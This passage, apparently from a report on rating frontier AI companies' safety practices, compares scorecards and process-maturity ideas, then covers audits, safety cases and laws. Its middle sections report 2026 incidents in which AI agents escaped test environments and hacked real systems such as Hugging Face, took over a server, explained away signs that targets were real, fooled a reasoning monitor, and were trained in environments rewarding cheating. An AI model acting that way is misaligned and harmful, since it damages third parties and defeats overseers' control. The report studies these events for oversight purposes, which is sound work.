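The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, covers much more than frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The December edition grades eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains, including current harms and information sharing. Eight experts read the evidence, including the companies' survey answers, and grade each domain from A to F. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

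AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers a wide range of safety practices. Both scorecards score Google DeepMind well above Meta, but SaferAI scores Meta one point higher.

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C | D |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | C+ | D+ |

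Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because the other two scorecards count safety research and documents about individual models and SaferAI's does not. Within the frameworks, they found that Meta committed more clearly to risk modeling and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

But scope cannot be the whole explanation. The index has a separate domain for safety frameworks, whose four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, and Google DeepMind is still a full grade ahead of Meta in that domain. The experts may have judged the quality of the commitments as well as how explicit they were. The institute praises Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive but says its trigger for safeguards is too high and it is unclear who makes the decisions. Google DeepMind,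 unlike Meta, also completed the institute's survey.

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is too small to mean much. Meta scored 50 on the pause policy and Google DeepMind scored 10, a gap worth 1.3 points overall. If both had received the same score on that criterion, Google DeepMind would be ahead.

Letter grades can hide or create differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in the index, but Anthropic's average is 2.67, just 0.03 short of a B-, and OpenAI's is 2.31. Averaging can also obscure low grades in existential safety, the subject that matters most here, which covers plans for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D in it, and the other five companies got an F. Anthropic's A- for information sharing helps to offset its D in the overall average.

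Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had proposed a simpler approach in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four companies had published frameworks. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but they did not use it to grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria, such as robustness, leave open which practices would satisfy them. The checklist they use instead is more specific, so a company can see what is missing. But an expert grading robustness can give a lower grade because a threshold is too high, while an assessor using a checklist mainly records that the company has one.

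### Commitments and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score highly for thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if its auditors lack expertise or independence. Readers can easily forget this because the scale describes implementation at 90 per cent with the words "appears complete, robust, and mature", although nobody at SaferAI examined the implementation.

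Companies may also do more or less than they promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Another company might have careful procedures that it never published. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so unlike a CMM appraisal team, it could not detect either case.

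The link between SaferAI's scores and safety therefore depends on two untested assumptions, that companies with better frameworks behave more safely and that this safer behaviour prevents harm. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median and the best commitments could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They offer no evidence for that assumption, which raises the same question of predictive validity that the software studies examined for more than a decade.

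A low score is easier to defend as a judgment of the framework than of the company's private conduct. If a framework is too vague for anyone to show that the company broke it, a low score is accurate whatever the company does in private. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at holding them to account. The CMM had a similar tension between its assessments, which served learning, and its evaluations, which served accountability.

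### When companies rewrite their frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, so the researchers could compare the versions. They did not publish complete scores for the older ones, but they list the changes that cost points.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testers would test the safeguards | xAI may show outside testers fuller versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards and evaluations |
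| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement immediately | xAI may notify law enforcement | Incident procedures, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024 | Speeding it up substantially compared with "historical rates" | Thresholds, acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so | Advice and challenge |

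A company may have good reasons for these changes, such as learning that a threshold was badly chosen or simplifying the document while improving its internal procedures. Neither company explained its changes well enough for an outsider to tell whether it had good reasons. The Future of Life Institute listed the publication of xAI's formal framework as progress, while SaferAI recorded some of the same revision as a weakening. Both can be right, because the institute compared a finished framework with a draft and SaferAI compared individual promises.

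Google DeepMind's new version also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors have already created. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard can give the rest an excuse to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real problem that a scoring method cannot solve, and SaferAI's method counts the clauses as a weakness.

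Stelling and colleagues report that, one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed a security requirement that the model had to meet. The requirement had previously covered some highly sophisticated insiders. A score for the final text does not show when the change was made.

Anthropic made a much larger change in 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards in time. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety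 Roadmap" and regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

SaferAI had finished its assessment by then, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is a score for version 2.2. Losing the pause commitment could lower that score. As a rough estimate from the published weights, if Anthropic's score on that criterion fell from 50 to 0 and nothing else changed, its total would drop from about 34.3 to 32.6, and OpenAI would take first place with 33.3. An assessor might give more than 0, however, since xAI got 50 for a heavily qualified statement. Version 3.0 also has a section on external review of the risk reports, which could raise other scores.

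The new structure is awkward for a method based only on frameworks. If the details of Anthropic's safeguards are now in its risk reports, an assessor following SaferAI's current rule would ignore them, although they would have counted under the 2024 edition. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so an assessor has to choose which document to score. SaferAI chose the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. The policy has kept changing since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

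## 2026: What a process score can say about rare catastrophes

Readers of SaferAI's percentages probably want to know how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, but there has been no catastrophe to check the percentages against. The percentages came closest to being tested in 2026, when four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during safety tests.

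### The case for judging the process

Advanced safeguards often depend on routine work. One safeguard is to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for dangerous plans. Anthropic tries not to train a model on this text, because the model could learn to hide its real reasoning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it accidentally trained on chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations in software that had grown untidy. This was a failure of configuration management, which the CMM places at Level 2, and it required no misunderstanding of AI, but it could have undermined a much more sophisticated method.

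In April 2026 Anthropic adopted a remedy that Humphrey would have recognized. For about a month, it froze all changes to its production training environments, the tasks and scoring rules used to train a model. It wrote a common specification, rebuilt its review process and required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before a model trained on it again. More than 10 per cent of the environments had problems.

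Weak processes also tend to fail when people are in a hurry. Before the freeze, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms. Its suppliers were in a hurry too. Irregular, a startup that tests how well AI models can hack, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. An assessor cannot predict whether people on such a schedule will skip a check, but can ask who has the authority to postpone a test and whether anyone has ever used it.

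Process evidence is also available early enough to act on. Waiting to see which AI company has a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of rating them. In March 2026 an assessor could have asked a developer to say who confirms that a test network is closed before each test, and to show the records. A developer with no such records could have fixed that problem the same week, whatever the probability of disaster.

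### Three thousand clean releases

A clean record is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that every model release has the same probability p of leading to a catastrophe, and that releases are independent of one another. The probability that n releases in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

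(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that all frontier developers together release 60 models a year.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 1 year |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 years |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not a demanding standard, because at 60 releases a year it would mean a catastrophe about every 17 years. The bound is also only an upper limit on the rate, so 60 clean releases would be expected even if the true rate were one in a million.

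The assumptions that releases are independent and equally risky both make the record look more informative than it is. A company's next model usually shares methods, staff and suppliers with its last one. The record of a model that was too weak to help with a biological attack also provides little evidence about the safety of one that is strong enough.

Researchers would need far more data to check whether a score predicts catastrophe. If low-scoring companies had one catastrophe in 500 releases and high-scoring companies had one in 2,000, researchers would need about 7,850 releases from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard approximation for comparing rare events. Those releases would include about 20 catastrophes. Harter and colleagues, by comparison, had 7,545 defects from a single software division, and part of their result was still statistically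 weak.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem by testing safeguards one at a time. Suppose three of them stand between a model under test and the outside world: a closed network, a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, and a person who responds to alarms. By the same rule, 30 trials of each without a failure put its failure rate below 1 in 10. If the three fail independently, all of them fail together less than once in 1,000 times, and the company has learned this from 90 trials instead of 3,000 releases. (The three limits hold at once with about 86 per cent confidence, so a careful engineer would run more trials.)

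I think the best reason to collect process evidence is that an assessor can check whether each safeguard exists, how often staff test it, and whether one mistake could disable all three. If one could, multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would understate the risk. If a mistake that disables every safeguard happens once in 20 tests, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 20, however many safeguards there are.

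### Models that change faster than procedures

The pace of AI development adds to the difficulty that the CMM had with unprecedented systems. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

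A CMMI rating lasts three years. If AI progress continued at its recent pace, a rating awarded to Anthropic today would have to cover as much progress as nearly six years would have brought at the earlier speed. Paulk and colleagues expected an organization to need about two years to climb one of the higher levels, so a company could finish writing a procedure after the models it was written for were no longer in use. Anthropic concluded in April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. These are good reasons not to rely on an old score, but weaker reasons not to assess processes at all, since a company whose models change quickly needs to check its safeguards more often.

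People who see the same evidence can still disagree about what a process requires. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can get credit on a checklist for having a threshold, and the checklist may still not show a dispute over whether its models have crossed it.

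Outsiders could not settle the dispute either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster.

Companies may also write their documents to score well. A promise to test safeguards takes only a few minutes to draft, so the company with the best-written document may just have the best drafters. Dated records of tests, including those that went badly, are harder to produce just to raise a score.

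### Break-ins during safety tests

To learn how dangerous a model could be as a hacker, developers give it an exercise, such as breaking into a fictional company's systems to find hidden information. They switch off the usual safeguards against hacking to see the model's full ability, so the test environment is the main thing that keeps the model away from real targets.

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before anyone outside the company heard of it. OpenAI reports that in May its agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. Late that month some agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the server. The responders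 closed the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but what is known about those signals comes mostly from the company itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

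OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models reached the real systems of three organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it open, and neither company knew. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

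Meta and Google had the same supplier, Irregular. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* reports that a Meta model got out through a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems in May. Google said the model stopped each time it recognized that the target was real, so the company did not count the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

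None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, but they are evidence about whether a company can keep a capable model where it intends to, which is one part of catastrophic risk. They have little bearing on whether a customer could get help with a biological weapon, which depends largely on safeguards in the released products.

### Failures that the CMM would recognize

The table pairs findings from OpenAI and Anthropic with the closest of the CMM's 18 key process areas. The matches are a matter of judgment, because the CMM was not written with AI systems in mind.

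| Finding | Company | Nearest key process area |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and supplier misunderstood each other about internet access | Anthropic | Software subcontract management |
| No check before the tests revealed the open connection | Anthropic | Software configuration management |
| Staff saw agents misusing a server and let the evaluation continue | OpenAI | Software project tracking and oversight |
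| The importance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents | OpenAI | Intergroup coordination |
| New training environments outpaced the people checking them | Anthropic | Software quality assurance |
| Many research workloads shared the same credentials | OpenAI | None, since the CMM has no area for security |
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating | OpenAI | Defect prevention, in part |
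| Models explained away signs that their targets were real | Anthropic | None |
| Audits before release gave no warning of this behaviour | Anthropic | None |

The first row is almost a textbook case of a company that chooses a subcontractor carefully but does not check its work. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four laboratories each losing control of a model would be a matter of model capability. This is mostly right for the Irregular cases. Anthropic now requires testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and to state what the model may and may not touch, which is similar to what a CMM appraiser would have asked for.

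OpenAI's test questions also had a quality problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to look elsewhere, though some of the 198 may only have been very hard.

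The findings without a match are harder to dismiss as someone else's responsibility. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment, but it later withdrew much of that diagnosis. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, behaved much the same when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. I give the later account more weight because a company has little reason to revise its first account in this direction unless it believes the new one.

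A process score would miss the differences between models that Anthropic found in a further experiment. Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation and put several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The tests followed the same procedure with each model, so an appraisal of that procedure would have given the same rating each time. Anthropic warns that a simulation may not predict how the models would behave outside one.

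Some of the difference between models may come from how companies train them, which is also a process. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This comparison is closer to an experimental link between a process and its results than anything in the responsible AI literature. But the training was extreme, the attacks were simulated, and Anthropic could not find a definite cause for the reasoning that Mythos 5 displayed in the real incident. Checking training environments carefully probably helps, but it doesn't account for everything.

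The incidents are also evidence against treating safeguards as independent. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old records, one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same mistake would have defeated both the model's own judgment and the monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets agents read at OpenAI included credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards like these would underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

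A good process can also miss the source of a failure. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer, and an appraiser would probably have rated the effort highly. By the company's own account, the work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, much as appraisals of the Shuttle's software never covered its booster seals.

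### Four companies and one supplier

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind ranked first, second, fourth and fifth among the 12 companies that SaferAI rated. If only these four had incidents, and incidents struck the 12 at random, the chance that all four would be in the top five is 5 in 495, or about 1 per cent. Taken at face value, this would mean that companies with better safety frameworks tend to have more break-ins.

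The number of tests each company runs is a more likely explanation. Companies with very capable models have more reason to run hacking tests, and they run many of them. Suppose company A makes 140,000 test runs and 1 in 20,000 ends in a break-in, while company B makes 5,000 and 1 in 5,000 does. A should expect seven break-ins and B one, although each of B's runs is four times as likely to end in one. A company that never tests its models for hacking ability will have no such incidents, but it may be the most dangerous.

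The number of independent cases is also smaller than the number of companies. Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the same issue that a customer reported on 30 July. Its environment used an invented company name that matched a real website, and several developers' models targeted that site. The four companies' cases are therefore closer to a single failure than to four separate ones. After the first two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern, and the later disclosures from Meta and Google added fewer independent cases than they seemed to.

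Public knowledge of these incidents depends on which companies search for them and choose to disclose them. With 6 such runs among 141,006, a company that read 1,000 at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding none, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, only while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Another company with the same incidents could have searched less and reported none.

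Google had thought its incidents did not need public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies involved. California has made a larger allegation against OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports that the state's lawsuit accuses the company of disclosing more than 80 losses of control to investigators but only 27 to the public. No court has tested the claim, and not all of the 80 were successful attacks. Counting less serious events may make the totals far larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

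Suppliers tell outsiders even less. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that Irregular's account had no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria for verifying improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular did publish a rough rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Comparing companies would require that rate from each of them, along with the number of runs, how many of those runs someone had read, and what that person counted as an incident.

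## 2025–2026: Audits, safety cases and legal duties

An outsider who wants more than a company's own account can ask whether a safety procedure exists, whether staff follow it and whether it works. For example, a company might require two managers to approve every copy of an unreleased model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Staff might ignore the rule, or they might follow it while a hacker who controls one of the servers storing the weights copies them without approval.

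SaferAI's scores mostly show whether a company has promised such a rule. Audits, safety cases and laws can add evidence about whether staff follow it and whether it would stop a thief, though some add little.

### Audits and assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential records check frontier developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that public documents leave out too much, such as the exact conditions of a test or a bad result that the company withheld. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) resemble maturity levels, but they grade the audit, not the company. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, so customers of a company that advertises an AAL-2 audit still have to read the auditor's findings.

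| Level | Time | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model, the company's statements, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Logs, decision records, interviews across departments, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample; deliberate fraud | $1 million or more |
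| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and relevant internal messages; constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now sell or supply outside evaluations, so some were describing their own line of work.

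They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, for instance when a company gives a model a new tool. They warn against auditing the wrong part of a company, since a developer may protect its public product well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

### Embedded evaluators

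In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The case for embedding evaluators is that outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

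Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's next choice, METR, looks stronger. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results.

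Control over publication was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. A favourable first report from a new evaluator is therefore weaker evidence than a favourable report from METR.

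OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model alignment.
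- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The pilot gives Transluce much less access than an OpenAI employee has, and Transluce calls the two "not comparable" in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Models used only by a company's own staff also fall outside the published scope of Google's and Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. However, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

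Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for such work exist yet. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge.

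Apollo Research's four months with training data and monitoring records come close to AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues define it, while Transluce's six weeks are nearer to AAL-1. AAL-2 also depends on frank interviews across a company, and these may be difficult to get at OpenAI. The company dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

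### A safety case for one model's weights

An auditor usually starts from a company's claims and checks them. In a safety case, the company has to set out the whole argument itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, defines one as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* explains. A skeleton for the unreleased model might look like this:

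| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | An outsider is acceptably unlikely to get a usable copy of the weights before release | The three supporting claims |
| Scope | This model and these servers, against thieves who cannot enter the building | A list of the servers and everyone with access |
| No other copies | The weights exist only on these servers | A search of the company's other storage |
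| Slow copying | The servers can send out at most 5 gigabytes a day | Failed attempts by hired hackers to exceed the limit |
| Detection | Security staff would notice a theft within a week | 20 unannounced drills, all successful |

If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief would need 200 days to copy them, and staff would notice long before that. A reviewer, whose job is to attack this argument, might point out that a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 50 days. The argument would still hold. But staff are less certain to notice than it suggests, since 20 successful drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

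Then an engineer raises the limit to 500 gigabytes a day to move data to a new building. A compressed copy now takes half a day, and the main claim fails even though everyone has followed the two-approval rule. The safety case is useful here because it shows which setting the company must not change without redoing the argument.

The scope of a safety case deserves as much attention as its evidence. Long (2026) points out in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that designers who draw a system's boundary too narrowly never address some of the risks they are responsible for. In the paper's example, they leave someone else to deal with a thief who bribes a guard.

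Claims about protecting weights are fairly easy to support because engineers can measure network traffic, but a claim that a model will not turn against its developer is much harder. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer would have to make: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not reveal a tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Long is doubtful that established safety engineering transfers to such questions, because they raise unsolved scientific problems. AISI has acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, or even how to specify its main claim.

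OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases only as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company. Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. Transluce's staff will see some of the documents, which should help show whether the documents contain real arguments.

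### The same weights under a score, an audit and a safety case

Suppose staff copied the weights 500 times last year and skipped the second approval ten times. An assessor who read only the safety framework would give the company full credit for the rule. An auditor who checked 60 of the 500 copies at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, so the company would still pass more than one time in four.

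| Evidence | Does the rule exist? | Did staff follow it? | Would it stop a thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework score | Yes, if the company published it | Unknown | Unknown |
| AAL-2 audit | Yes | Tested on a sample | Partly tested, if auditors try to break in |
| Safety case | Yes, if the argument depends on it | Known only if the company includes the records | The company has to argue this, and reviewers can attack the argument |

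Audits and safety cases work best together. Only an auditor can tell people outside the company whether the traffic limit in the safety case matches the one set on the servers. An auditor who has no safety case to work from may spend weeks checking approvals that a hacker would bypass. A maturity score costs much less than either and lets outsiders compare a dozen companies, so it is a reasonable way to decide which to examine first.

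### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, no outside auditor routinely checks that companies follow their frameworks, and the law does not specify how well they must protect the weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

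A duty to keep published promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. SaferAI rewards explicit commitments, so a company's assessors may want it to publish commitments that its lawyers would rather leave out.

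The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to assess each year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Before releasing a model, they must also justify in a report to the EU's AI Office why its risks are acceptable. This report is close to a safety case. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. These requirements go further than SB 53 towards testing whether safeguards work, though the Code does not clarify what "appropriate" access for evaluators means in practice.

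Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of developers' practices from 2028. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, and a yearly audit will be out of date for much of the year at companies that release models every few months.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and each company chooses its evaluator and negotiates the evaluator's access. Signing it shows only that a company has promised to allow an outside evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when announcing the November agreements, so it may have helped bring them about.

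### When audits and safety cases become paperwork

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to define their own tests, and a public body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. AI companies are moving faster to create their own body. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards organization by early 2027. Standards written by the companies could still be useful, but outsiders would have less reason to trust them.

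Evaluators also have something to lose by being too critical, as assessors did when contracts depended on CMM ratings. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which requires OpenAI's agreement. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company pay for the audit, but a company that can refuse access still has influence over an evaluator it does not pay.

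In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise that missed the danger. AI companies could likewise assume their models are safe after a few years of releases without a catastrophe.

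David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and argued that the problem goes deeper than specific rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will find a way. This is a good argument against trusting documents alone and for having outsiders on site, because a company's culture is easier to judge in person than from its published policies.

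External evaluations are harder to treat as a formality when evaluators can disclose the limits of their work. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a similar right to explain the limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to show either evaluator how it protects its model weights, readers should be able to learn that the evaluator did not check those protections.
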